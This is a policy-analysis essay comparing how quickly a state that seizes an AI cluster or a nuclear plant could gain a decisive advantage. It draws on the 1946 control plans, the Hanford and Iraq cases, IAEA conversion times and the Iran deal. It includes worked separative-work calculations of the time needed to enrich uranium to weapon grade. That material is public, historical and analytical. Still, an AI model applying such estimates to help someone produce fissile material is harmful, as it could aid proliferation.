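# How quickly a seized AI cluster could give a decisive advantage, compared with a seized nuclear plant

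## What happens after a seizure, and which times matter

In 1946 American planners proposed that one international authority own every plant in the world that could make the explosive material for atomic bombs. The authority would have no army capable of defending its plants, but the planners argued that a government would gain little by seizing the one on its territory. Other countries would have similar plants, and the government would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war. Some researchers have since revived the idea of international control for advanced AI, which raises the same concern about seizure. A government that sends soldiers into a data centre may profit from it in much less than a year, and possibly before other governments can respond.

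### The remedy of 1946

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) designed the scheme for the US State Department in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. An Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, the large reactors and the separation plants, and would spread them over several countries to keep a strategic balance. The consultants conceded that no guard the United Nations could post would hold off the host country's army. They relied instead on the plants in other countries, so that a seizure by one government need not put the rest at a disadvantage. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of the scheme to the United Nations that June as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), and it failed. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers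 mostly treat that failure as a warning, though the proposals also widened the range of ideas that people will consider for AI.

A seizure is a host state's open takeover, by force or decree, of a facility on its territory that it does not own or control alone. The planners' remedy requires other countries to have comparable facilities within their own borders that they can take over in response (a counter-seizure), and enough time for those facilities to affect the outcome. Either condition is nearly useless without the other. A country with no reactor would spend a year's warning building one, and with only a week's warning, even a country that had a reactor would lose before it produced anything. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* links the two conditions, saying that the plan would give time to prepare for atomic war "if we take over the available facilities". For AI, governments could meet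 the first condition by choosing where to build. The second is in doubt, and depends much more on how the technology works.

### Two clocks

Two periods begin when a site is seized. The first is the *time to advantage*, which ends when the seizing state holds a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, cannot stop it from imposing its will on them. The state has to get through three stages. First, it must gain working control of the site. Occupying it with soldiers is not enough, because somebody has to run the reactor or log in to the machines, and the staff may have fled, refused to help, or damaged equipment as they left. Second, the state must produce the capability, which means bombs in one case and a capable model at work in the other. Third, it must turn that capability into power over other states. People can easily mistake the length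 of the second stage for the total.

The other time that matters is the *response time*, which is how long other states need to detect the seizure, decide what to do and make the action take effect. A US assessment of how to verify the START treaty on strategic arms made a similar division between collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures in time (cited in *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan 2026, an economic model of agreements to pause AI development).

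An open seizure should make detection quick, and the 1946 consultants expected it to act as an instant alarm. But Baruch warned that a state might prepare in secret beforehand and so complete part of its work before others know to respond. A government may also know that troops have entered a computing hall without knowing what the computers now run. The decision to respond can be slow for purely political reasons. Baruch pointed out that the United Nations Charter allowed punishment only if all five great powers agreed, and he wanted to remove the veto for atomic violations because there would be no time for long debate. Once they decide to act, other states can carry out a counter-seizure, or they can retake or destroy the seized site (counter-action). Counter-action requires no plant of their own but may start the war they hoped to avoid.

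A response to a seizure works if it takes effect before the seizing state gains a decisive advantage. Modellers of AI agreements call the time available to respond the response window.

Nuclear inspectors already use a comparison of this kind. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect a diversion of material in roughly the time a state would need to convert it into bomb components. The rule assumes a well-prepared state, with every facility in place, every process tested and every non-nuclear part of the bomb assembled. Even so, if detection takes as long as conversion, the decision to respond and the response itself both come after the components exist.

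Rivals who respond by seizing a second plant face a further delay, because they have only then begun production there. Simple arithmetic shows why the length of the first clock then matters so much. Suppose that two plants produce bomb material at the same steady rate, and that the seizing state needs *T* months to make enough for a decisive advantage. If it has a head start of *h* months, its rivals will have a fraction 1 − *h*/*T* of that amount on the day it reaches its goal.

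How much a two-month head start matters depends on how far away the goal is. If the goal is twelve months away, rivals will have five-sixths as much as the leader when the leader reaches it, and a state facing five-sixths of its own arsenal is not obviously able to dictate terms. If the goal is three months away, rivals will have a third as much. If it is six weeks away, they will not have started.

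The assumption of steady output favors the rivals. In Gan's model, AI research speeds up as AI models improve, because they help with the research. If that is right, a head start could grow after the rivals begin.

### How a nuclear plant makes bomb material

A nuclear bomb needs *fissile material*, uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In this reaction, a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a shortage of this material is the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. The planners of 1946 therefore worried most about the plants that make it.

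One of the two ways to make material for a bomb is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. (Isotopes are versions of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons.) An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, today usually with gas centrifuges. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, gives the usual thresholds. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, the IAEA treats 20 per cent as the point where a weapon could use the material directly, and weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 per cent.

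The effort of enriching uranium does not rise in proportion to these percentages. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that enriching to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the work needed for weapons grade. This is roughly because most of the unwanted atoms are removed early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 5 per cent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, the plant must remove 860 of the other atoms. To reach 20 per cent it must remove 965, and to go from there to 90 per cent it must remove only about 27 more. So the time to a bomb depends heavily on what uranium the plant held on the day it was seized.

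In a reactor, uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which workers then separate chemically from the spent fuel. This is easier than enrichment because uranium and plutonium are different elements, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. A state that seizes a reactor but has no separation plant has no bomb material. The IAEA assumes that a first-generation bomb takes eight kilograms of plutonium.

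The planners hoped to give the offender more work by keeping stocks of fissile material small and denaturing them, which means mixing in another isotope of the same element so that nobody could readily use the material in a bomb. Baruch thought the public overrated denaturing, and for plutonium he was right. Friess and colleagues note that typical plutonium from power reactors would work even in a first-generation weapon, although only 50 to 60 per cent of it is the isotope that designers prefer. Diluting uranium works better, but a state with an enrichment plant can undo it.

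### What an AI cluster holds

An AI *cluster* is a large number of specialised chips, often many thousands, wired together to work on one problem. The model is a big file of numbers, called *weights*, and the software to run them. *Training* produces the weights. The chips pass huge amounts of data through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. This takes weeks to months for the largest models. *Inference* is running the finished model, when the chips load the weights and compute a response to each request. Training and inference can use the same chips, but as Gan points out, computing power used for one is not available for the other.

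How soon the state can use a seized cluster depends largely on whether it holds usable weights. If it does, the state has a complete trained model and the software and keys needed to run it. The slow and expensive training is already done, so the state can go almost straight to inference. If the operators deleted the weights, never stored them there or locked them with keys the state cannot get, the state must train a model itself. It might instead bring in weights from elsewhere, by theft or from its own laboratories, which would also let it skip training.

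A cluster with model weights is a little like a stockpile of weapon-grade metal, and a cluster without them is more like the plant that makes the metal. But each bomb uses up a few kilograms of plutonium, and when the stockpile runs out, the next bomb has to wait for the next batch. Running a model uses electricity but doesn't use up the weights, so from the first day the state can run as many copies as its chips can support.

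| Stage | Nuclear plant | Cluster with usable weights | Cluster without weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working control | Skilled operators, uranium supply, safe running | Staff or log-ins, power, cooling | Staff or log-ins, power, cooling |
| Producing the capability | Enrich uranium, or irradiate it and separate plutonium; then build bombs | Load the model and run it | Assemble data and code, train for weeks to months, then run the model |
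| Power over rivals | Enough bombs, and the means to deliver them | Military or other results that rivals cannot block | Military or other results that rivals cannot block |

Having the weights shortens only the middle stage. That could still account for most of the time saved, because the 1946 estimate was about production. But if turning a model's work into military power takes many months, the state with the stolen model has to wait that long too.

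### Where each clock stops

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a decisive strategic advantage as a position from which one actor could achieve world domination with nobody able to challenge it effectively. This is close to the meaning of decisive advantage used above, and it is very hard to meet. The agenda also defines *breakout time*, which is easy to confuse with time to advantage, as how long a state needs to reach a forbidden capability once it stops complying with an agreement. That capability may be modest. If a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, a state has broken out when it completes one, even if the resulting model isn't dangerous.

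A seized nuclear plant would also take longer to give a useful advantage than to produce a first bomb. Baruch estimated the time needed to make a single bomb, then remarked that "no nation would think of starting a war with only one bomb". The Acheson-Lilienthal Report instead estimated the time needed to make enough bombs to have an important influence on the outcome of a war. Both estimates assumed that nobody else had the weapon, since Baruch's plan would have disposed of existing bombs. A state that seized a cluster today would face rivals with nuclear arsenals, and would have to overcome those arsenals or make them irrelevant before its advantage was decisive.

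Even overtaking a rival in AI may not give a decisive advantage. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months while another country secretly advances and overtakes it. The leader then restarts and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. In his main results, Gan treats being overtaken as losing the strategic position, which he acknowledges is an assumption and not a finding of the model.

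A fair comparison therefore has to use similar milestones for both. The time to get a model running should be compared with the time to build a first bomb, and the time to reach military dominance with the time to build a war-winning arsenal. Comparing a model that answers its first question within a day with an arsenal that takes a year makes AI look 365 times as fast, but much of that difference may come from the choice of milestones. Even comparing a running model with a first bomb is rough, because a single bomb can destroy a city on the day it is ready, while what a newly captured model can do on its first day depends on the model.

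## What planners wrote in 1946 and 1947 about the time after a seizure

The American consultants estimated in a single sentence of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a seizing state would need "a year or more", and they published no calculation to support it. Over the next thirteen months, scientists, diplomats and military officials gave their own figures. Several also estimated about a year, but a group of scientists from the wartime bomb programme warned that in one situation it could take only "some months".

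### A year, not several years

Most of the longer figures in these documents are for a country that starts with no plant, so they don't amount to a promise of several years' warning after a seizure. In the last part of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants thought such a country would need a major programme "surely lasting many years", even if it had all of America's theoretical knowledge. Dean Acheson's committee, which supervised them, took as its example a nation with the industry, scientists and raw materials to arm itself within five years. In the letter that introduces the report, the committee seriously doubted that any nation other than Britain or Canada could move that fast. A state that seized a working plant would skip the construction, which would presumably take most of those years.

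*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also estimated that a country that already had a reactor might need "some two or three years" to turn the material from it into a small number of weapons. This estimate applied only to the "safe" power reactors that governments and companies could run under licence in the consultants' plan. These reactors would burn denatured uranium-235 or plutonium and contain no other uranium or thorium, so they would use up fissile material without making more. To get bombs from one, a government would have to shut it down, clean the radioactive fission products out of the fuel, remove the denaturant and set up plants to make the weapons.

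The consultants used that figure to argue that nations could safely run these reactors themselves. It does not apply to the authority's own plants, which the consultants classed as dangerous because the plants already made bomb material or could after minor changes. A government that seized one of those plants would get more bombs, and sooner, than it could from a power reactor.

### The conditions behind the year

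The consultants told the major powers that they need not feel insecure, provided that the authority did several things:

- It should keep its stocks of bomb material as small as sensible economics and engineering allowed.
- It should denature those stocks where practicable, or keep them too dilute for bombs.
- It should design its production plants to be as little dangerous as possible.
- It should spread plants and stocks over several countries, in a balance fixed by its charter.

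Spreading the plants is the only one of these measures that does not lengthen the time a seizing state needs.

The consultants did not say how much material counted as a small stock. This is a serious gap, because a government that captures enough finished metal for twenty bombs does not have to run the plant. Their hopes for atomic power also conflicted with keeping stocks small, because they expected that the authority would have to stockpile "appreciable quantities" of denatured material before anyone could build the safe reactors. A world with a large nuclear power industry would therefore have had large stocks, and its safety would have depended heavily on how well denaturing worked.

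*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that a United Nations guard might be desirable but would be at most "little more than a token". The likely sites make this hard to dispute. Admiral Turner, one of the American officers who advised Baruch's delegation, thought the large plants would logically go to the five great powers because they were the main industrial countries. To hold such a plant, a guard would have had to defeat a great power's army on its own soil.

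The consultants wanted a seizure to serve as a warning. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that under any acceptable plan, danger signals must be unambiguous and come early enough for other nations to act. This was one reason the consultants distrusted a system in which nations ran their own plants and inspectors visited them. An inspector would have to work out whether somebody was running a lawful operation in an unlawful way, and they argued that it is far easier to notice an operation that should not exist at all. When a government marches troops into an international plant, other nations can recognize the danger without having to interpret ambiguous evidence.

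The planners were also thinking about public opinion, and thought it essential that signals be "clear, simple, and vivid". A democratic government that wants to prepare for atomic war has to persuade its voters, and soldiers at the gates of a reactor are easier to explain than a discrepancy in uranium accounts. An open seizure might therefore speed up both detection and the decision to respond.

### How much time denaturing could add

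The public focused on denaturing as the clever part of the plan. Time magazine called the consultants' brief passage about it the "heart & soul" of their report and thought the plan's effectiveness depended on it. Outsiders could not check because the technical facts were secret.

General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb programme, called together some of its leading scientists to discuss how much safety denaturing could provide. The State Department released their statement on 9 April 1946, twelve days after it published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Twelve people signed the statement, including Hans Bethe, Glenn Seaborg, and Robert Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, who had both helped write the report.

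The scientists explained that removing a denaturant would require plants of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, the wartime uranium-enrichment site in Tennessee, though smaller. Building them and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plants already existed and were ready to run, bomb production would become significant in only "some months". The scientists thought it unwise to count on denaturing for as much as a year's delay unless other countries had reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

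In March the consultants had written that no known method could make an effective explosive from denatured material without first removing the denaturant. In April the scientists weakened this claim, writing that in some cases denaturing would not entirely prevent a weapon but only make it much less effective. They still expected denaturing to be useful as one part of a wider system, and pointed out that the March report had never claimed more than that.

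The shorter estimate is awkward for the plan because the authority itself would have run enrichment plants in several countries. A government that captured one along with a stock of denatured uranium could purify the material there. The dispersal that gave rivals something to take over could thus give the host a way around denaturing. (Encrypted weights, the nearest counterpart in AI, have a similar weakness if the state can also get the keys.)

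A state might also build a plant in secret. In August 1946 Groves told Baruch's delegation that it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes inside larger American industrial plants, according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946). If he was right, the assurance the April scientists asked for would have required inspectors to enter ordinary factories. Admiral Turner was willing to open all American industrial plants to inspectors if other countries did the same, though he expected trouble over trade secrets.

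### Baruch's twelve months

In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch told the United Nations in June 1946 that an illegal seizure might let a "malevolent nation" produce a single bomb in twelve months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared secretly and had the necessary facilities. A country starting from nothing might need several years. He added that any estimate of the warning time would be rough, and that the time would depend on how much safety the authority managed to design into its plants and how far the world had eliminated secret preparation. The passage appears in the same words in a cable that Australia's foreign minister sent home the same day (Evatt's *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* (1946)), so the twelve-month figure is not an error in a later transcript.

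Taken literally, Baruch's estimate implies slower production than the consultants expected, because a country that needs a year for its first bomb will need longer for an arsenal. Yet he was much more worried than they were about whether other nations could respond in time. The consultants had stressed that other nations would have a substantial period in which to take measures of defense, whereas Baruch opposed the veto because he saw no time for debate.

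He wanted governments to agree on the penalties in advance. He listed the seizure of any plant or other property of the authority as an offence, alongside illegal possession of a bomb, and asked that the treaty set penalties as immediate and certain as possible. If the penalty was already in the treaty and no great power could veto it, governments would have less to decide after a seizure. This would have shortened the response time but would not have changed the time a seizing state needed.

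On 30 December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission adopted its first report, including the ban on the veto, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Peter Kihss covered the vote for the *New York Herald Tribune*, in an article that appears in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. He reported that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, argued that the plan violated the United Nations Charter and that Gromyko would probably oppose it in the Security Council. Much of the *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) concerns more technical safeguards. One chapter covers the precautions needed to detect and prevent the diversion of uranium from declared enrichment plants. Such thefts would be secret, so they might never give the warning that the consultants expected from an open seizure.

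### Whether any bombs should remain

Baruch's delegation and its military advisers also saw that the warning time depended on whether anyone still had bombs, because a state that could get finished weapons would not need a year of production. At the August meeting, a Mr Gordon of the delegation pointed out that the warning would be very short if bombs existed anywhere, and considerably longer if governments had destroyed them all and made possession illegal.

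Admiral Turner saw a problem with abolishing atomic bombs, because fast reprisal would be especially important in the atomic age and would be much quicker and more effective if bombs remained. General Lemnitzer worried that if no international body held any bombs, a nation would have more reason to get some and use them. So in a world without bombs, a state that seized a plant would need longer to arm itself, but other states would also need longer to punish it.

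General Cabell suggested a compromise in which several powers could each hold different components of the bombs. None could then use the bombs alone, and the Security Council could call in the parts when it needed them. Others at the meeting objected that a great power might veto the call. Even without a veto, the parts would take time to assemble, so the bombs would not be available for instant use, which was the whole purpose of keeping them. The participants left the question open.

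### The War Department's year

By the spring of 1947 the US War Department had adopted the one-year figure for its own planning. Its article for the *Army-Navy Journal*, *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947), estimated that a violator would need one year after illegally seizing facilities to produce enough bombs for an important military capability.

The consultants had written "a year or more", making a year the minimum warning other countries could expect. The War Department instead treated a warning of about one year as "the most we can expect" from any system of international control. Officials concluded that the United States must indefinitely keep its knowledge and its industrial capacity to make atomic weapons, in accordance with international agreements. They also wanted other countries to accept, before the United States shared its knowledge, that enforcement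 might in the end mean war.

The planners were uneasy because their estimates implied that international control would bring the earliest date of an atomic attack forward, from between eight and fifteen years away to about six. Without control, they thought, other nations would need several years to complete one bomb and several more to build a significant number, so the American monopoly might last another eight to fifteen years. With control, the United States would presumably dispose of its bombs within about five years of an agreement. By then every nation would have access to the knowledge of how to make them, and any that openly broke the agreement could have a significant number a year later. Control would, however, give the United States a year's notice of the attack, when it might otherwise get none.

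The department made an exception for radioactive material spread without an explosion. Atomic power plants would produce it as a by-product, so a state might use it with little or no warning. Richard Tolman, a scientist with Baruch's delegation, had told the August meeting that such a weapon was not yet feasible, because nobody had a satisfactory way to disperse the material as a fine spray.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

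The planners used different starting points and different finishing lines, which makes their figures look more alike than they are.

| Source | Starting point | Finishing line | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, March 1946 | Seized plants of the authority | Enough weapons to influence a war | A year or more |
| *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, March 1946 | One power reactor with denatured fuel | A small number of weapons | Two or three years |
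| Scientists' statement, April 1946 | Denatured material, no plant to purify it | Enough material for a significant number of bombs | One to three years |
| Scientists' statement, April 1946 | Denatured material, plant ready to run | Significant bomb production | Some months |
| *The Baruch Plan*, June 1946 | A seized plant | One bomb | Twelve months, or much less with secret preparation |
| War Department, April 1947 | Seized facilities | A significant number of bombs | One year |

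All of these are judgments by very good experts, some of whom had built the only plants of this kind in the world. The consultants worked on the problem almost full time for more than seven weeks, visited Oak Ridge and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and had unlimited access to the facts they needed. But Barnard and colleagues had to leave some of those facts out for security reasons, and they offered their work as "a place to begin". Readers could not reconstruct the one-year estimate from what they published in 1946, and still cannot.

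The most important number the planners left out is how many bombs they had in mind. Suppose a state needs four months to get a seized plant running and make its first metal into bombs, and from then on completes one bomb a month. It will have five bombs after nine months and twenty after two years. If five bombs would have changed the course of a war in 1946, the consultants' estimate of "a year or more" was slightly too long. If it took twenty, the estimate was too short by a factor of two. These figures are invented, because the planners gave none to calculate from.

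The agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they all drew on one wartime programme, which began in October 1941 and tested a bomb in July 1945, and often on the same people. Oppenheimer and Thomas helped to write the March report and signed the April statement. Groves sat on Acheson's committee, convened the April scientists and advised Baruch's delegation, and the War Department had run the programme. None of the estimators had any experience of the case they were considering, in which a government takes over a plant that somebody else has designed to be hard to misuse.

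Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that policy in these negotiations often developed from short-term objectives, poorly thought-out criteria and poor information, which is a further reason for caution. The consultants also needed the interval to be long enough for their plan to look safe, while the War Department needed it to be short enough to justify keeping the bomb factories. Both settled on about a year, which is mildly reassuring because they had opposite interests.

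## How long it has taken to turn nuclear plants and stockpiles into bombs

The wartime record fits the planners' estimate of a year fairly well. The first American production reactor started up in September 1944, and a bomb made with Hanford plutonium exploded nine and a half months later. But a state that captures enriched uranium along with a plant could move faster, because much of the enrichment is already done. A small enrichment plant that takes half a year to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium would take about two days if it started with enriched uranium of the kind Iran had in 2025.

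### Hanford, 1943 to 1947

The wartime programme made its plutonium at Hanford, in Washington state. Construction of the first reactor there, B Reactor, began in October 1943, according to the Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020). Operators loaded the fuel eleven months later, and the chain reaction started on 26 September 1944. The bomb laboratory at Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium a little over four months after that, in early February 1945, according to a history from the department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). The reactor reached full power the same month, according to Hanford Site's *B Reactor*. The programme tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July, and the United States dropped another on Nagasaki on 9 August.

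Producing plutonium is slow because a reactor converts so little of its uranium into plutonium. At Hanford, it took about 4,000 pounds of uranium to make one pound of plutonium, according to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*. At that rate, workers would have to process about 32 tonnes of used fuel to get eight kilograms of plutonium, the amount inspectors count as one bomb's worth.

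A state that seized a working Hanford would skip the eleven months of construction. It might also skip part of the next four months, since the fuel in a reactor that has been running for a while already contains plutonium. Los Alamos was still working out how to build a bomb while it waited for material, and a later government with a finished design would not have to do that. But Hanford had three reactors with their own separation plants, and it had willing operators, whom a seizing government might lack.

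In August 1944, General Groves told General Marshall that one or more bombs powerful enough to affect the war would be ready by 1 August 1945, about a year away. According to OSTI's account, only the most optimistic people in the programme would have agreed with him. The electromagnetic enrichment plant at Oak Ridge kept breaking down, the gaseous diffusion plant had no working barrier, and the first Hanford reactor was unfinished. His forecast was right to within a week or so. The consultants who gave a similar estimate of "a year or more" in 1946 had just lived through that year, and it very likely influenced them.

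The first bomb was only part of what they were estimating, and the record of the next two years is less clear. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, omits the numbers from the debates over how many weapons to build, because those numbers were still secret. Later declassified figures put the stockpile at two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in the middle of 1946 and thirteen in the middle of 1947. That is less than one new bomb a month, even counting the two that the navy exploded at Bikini in July 1946.

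This was a peacetime pace, and a government preparing for war would have worked harder. Hanford's operators shut B Reactor down at the end of 1946 and did not restart it until 1948. Hewlett and Duncan describe the whole establishment in 1947 as little more than the remains of the wartime one. Still, the early output gives some idea of what a year could yield. By the end of 1945, fifteen months after B Reactor started, Hanford had probably supplied plutonium for about four bombs, of which one was tested, one was dropped on Nagasaki and two were in storage. That supports the consultants' estimate only if about four bombs were enough to influence a war.

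### Iraq's attempt to use its reactor fuel

In 1990 Iraq tried to make a bomb from nuclear fuel it already had. France and the Soviet Union had supplied highly enriched uranium for its research reactors, and the IAEA regularly checked that the fuel was still there. In mid-August, two weeks after invading Kuwait, the Iraqi leadership ordered its scientists to take the fuel and build a weapon within six months. This account comes from *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* by Albright (1997), who took part in the later inspections.

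Iraq meant to keep this seizure secret, unlike the seizures that the planners of 1946 imagined. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq intended to let the inspectors complete their routine visit in November 1990 and take the fuel after they left. It would then have had the uranium in metal form by about April 1991.

Iraq had little material to work with. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* lists the fuel that Iraq held in April 1991. The unused fuel contained about 12.6 kg of uranium-235, most of it in uranium enriched to 80 per cent. That is about half of the 25 kg the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Another 35.6 kg was in fuel that had already been in a reactor, which made it much harder to extract quickly. Iraq had to process both kinds to reach 25 kg.

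Iraq's scientists planned to dissolve the fuel, recover the uranium, enrich part of it further in 50 purpose-built centrifuges, and turn the result into metal, while other teams made the explosive package that compresses the metal, prepared a test site and studied how to deliver the bomb. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) reports that inspectors found no evidence of practical progress on the centrifuges, for which Iraq had counted on foreign help with the rotors. The project was several months late by January 1991, when allied bombing wrecked the equipment for processing the fuel. After the war the inspectors accounted for all the fuel.

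Experts still disagree about how long Iraq would have needed. Albright reports that inspectors thought it could have finished an explosive device by the middle or end of 1991, ten to sixteen months after the order, if it solved certain technical problems. Iraqi scientists told the inspectors that they could not have assembled a device before the end of 1992, more than two years after the order. The agency's director general told the United Nations that it was "uncertain" whether Iraq could have overcome the difficulties at all. According to FAS, several experts familiar with the inspections estimated that a crash effort with seized uranium would have taken 6 to 24 months. In 1992, weapon designers from four nuclear powers concluded that Iraq's broader programme, which aimed to enrich its own uranium, could have taken at least three more years.

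The captured fuel probably saved Iraq a year or more, but Iraq still could not have built a bomb in weeks. Most of the remaining time was needed for other steps, because Iraq had neither a finished design nor the equipment to purify the uranium. Albright estimates that if Iraq had prepared everything else in advance, it could have completed a weapon within a few weeks of receiving enough highly enriched uranium. Iraq instead faced ten months or more, which suggests that the secret preparation Baruch feared could save many months.

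### The IAEA's conversion times

IAEA inspectors assume in their planning that a state has already prepared to build a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of nuclear material that could not be ruled out as enough to make a bomb. It includes material lost in manufacturing, so it is larger than the amount in a finished weapon. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or above), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20 per cent.

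The *conversion time* is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material at the start | Conversion time |
| --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds, or as scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, inside fuel that has been in a reactor | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 3–12 months |

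Each row of the table adds a step to the one above it. Metal only needs shaping, while a compound must first be chemically converted into metal. Used fuel also needs chemical separation, and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment.

These estimates assume full preparation and leave out the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the bomb. Iraq in 1990 had both unused and used fuel, so by the table it should have needed three months at most, but the inspectors' most favorable estimate was more than three times as long. The table is best read as a set of minimum times, which suits an agency that wants to catch violations early.

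### How much enrichment work a stockpile saves

The last row of the table covers a wide range because enrichment time depends on the size of the plant and on the material that goes into it. Engineers measure the effort in *separative work units*, and describe a plant by the number of units it can do in a year. A plant takes in uranium (the feed) and divides it into a smaller amount with more uranium-235 (the product) and a larger amount with less (the tails). The work needed is

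work = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *T* × *V*(*t*) − *F* × *V*(*f*)

where *P*, *T* and *F* are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and *p*, *t* and *f* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The function *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)) gives a value to uranium at each level of enrichment. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium becomes purer in either direction. The formula thus compares the value of what comes out with the value of what went in.

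If the new owner of a small plant that can do 10,000 units a year wants 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 per cent, the plant must produce 25 / 0.9 = 27.8 kg of enriched uranium.

Starting from natural uranium, with 0.711 per cent uranium-235 in the feed and 0.3 per cent left in the tails, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The feed must supply all the uranium-235 that ends up in the product and the tails, so *F* = 27.8 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 6,060 kg. Almost all of it, about 6,030 kg, becomes tails.
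2. The values are *V*(0.90) = 1.758, *V*(0.003) = 5.771 and *V*(0.00711) = 4.869.
3. The product contributes 49 units and the tails 34,828, and subtracting 29,517 for the feed leaves about 5,360 units of work.
4. At 10,000 units a year, this takes 5,360 / 10,000 × 365 = 196 days.

Now suppose that the plant's store contains uranium already enriched to 60 per cent, and that the owner is in a hurry and leaves 20 per cent uranium-235 in the tails:

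1. The feed is 27.8 × (0.90 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 48.6 kg, of which 20.8 kg becomes tails.
2. The values are *V*(0.90) = 1.758, *V*(0.20) = 0.832 and *V*(0.60) = 0.081.
3. The product contributes 48.8 units and the tails 17.3, and subtracting 3.9 for the feed leaves about 62 units.
4. This takes 62 / 10,000 × 365 = 2.3 days.

Both cases use the same plant and make the same product, but the second takes about 1/86 as long. Two intermediate cases show how the time falls as the feed improves.

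| Feed | Tails | Feed needed | Work | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 units | 196 days |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 0.711% | 578 kg | 1,197 units | 44 days |
| 20% | 5% | 157 kg | 261 units | 10 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 units | 2 days |

The real times would be longer. Operators of a plant that makes reactor fuel have connected their centrifuges for that purpose, so they would have to rearrange the pipes or pass the uranium through the machines in several batches. The formula also assumes that the plant works as designed. Iraq's main enrichment plant, at Al Tarmiya, had a goal of 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. Its machines broke down so often, Albright reports, that by 1991 the programme behind it had made about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium and almost no highly enriched uranium. Iraqi engineers expected Al Tarmiya's yearly output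 to rise to between 40 and 50 kg if they could feed it uranium already enriched to 2.5 per cent.

Modern commercial enrichment plants are large enough to make the planners' year look optimistic. Some can do millions of units a year. By the same formula, a plant that does one million could turn natural uranium into enough material for a bomb in two days, and for more than 180 bombs in a year. If a state seized such a plant, enrichment would add little delay compared with rearranging the plant and building the bombs. For a plant of any given size, though, the time to the first bomb depends mainly on how enriched the starting material already is.

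### Iran's year, and what it left out

The American government wanted the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers to lengthen Iran's "breakout" time, the time it would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 of its first-generation centrifuges, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, and to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (which contains about 203 kg of uranium) to feed into them.

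The separative-work formula gives a time close to the target. If each centrifuge did 0.9 units of separative work a year, a common estimate for that model, the plant could do about 4,550 units a year. The permitted stock would yield about 6.7 kg of weapon-grade uranium with little extra work, and the other 21 kg would have to come from natural uranium. The whole job would take about 4,400 units, or just under a year. Without the limit on the stock, it could have been done much faster, even with the limit on centrifuges.

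The year did not include turning the uranium into metal, designing the bomb, assembling it or fitting it to a missile. Iran would have needed longer to make a usable weapon if it had left those steps until last, but it might have done some of them beforehand or at the same time. The calculation also assumed that Iran would use the plants inspectors knew about. Negotiators still had good reason to concentrate on uranium, because inspectors can weigh it and count centrifuges, whereas a team designing a bomb can work in an ordinary office.

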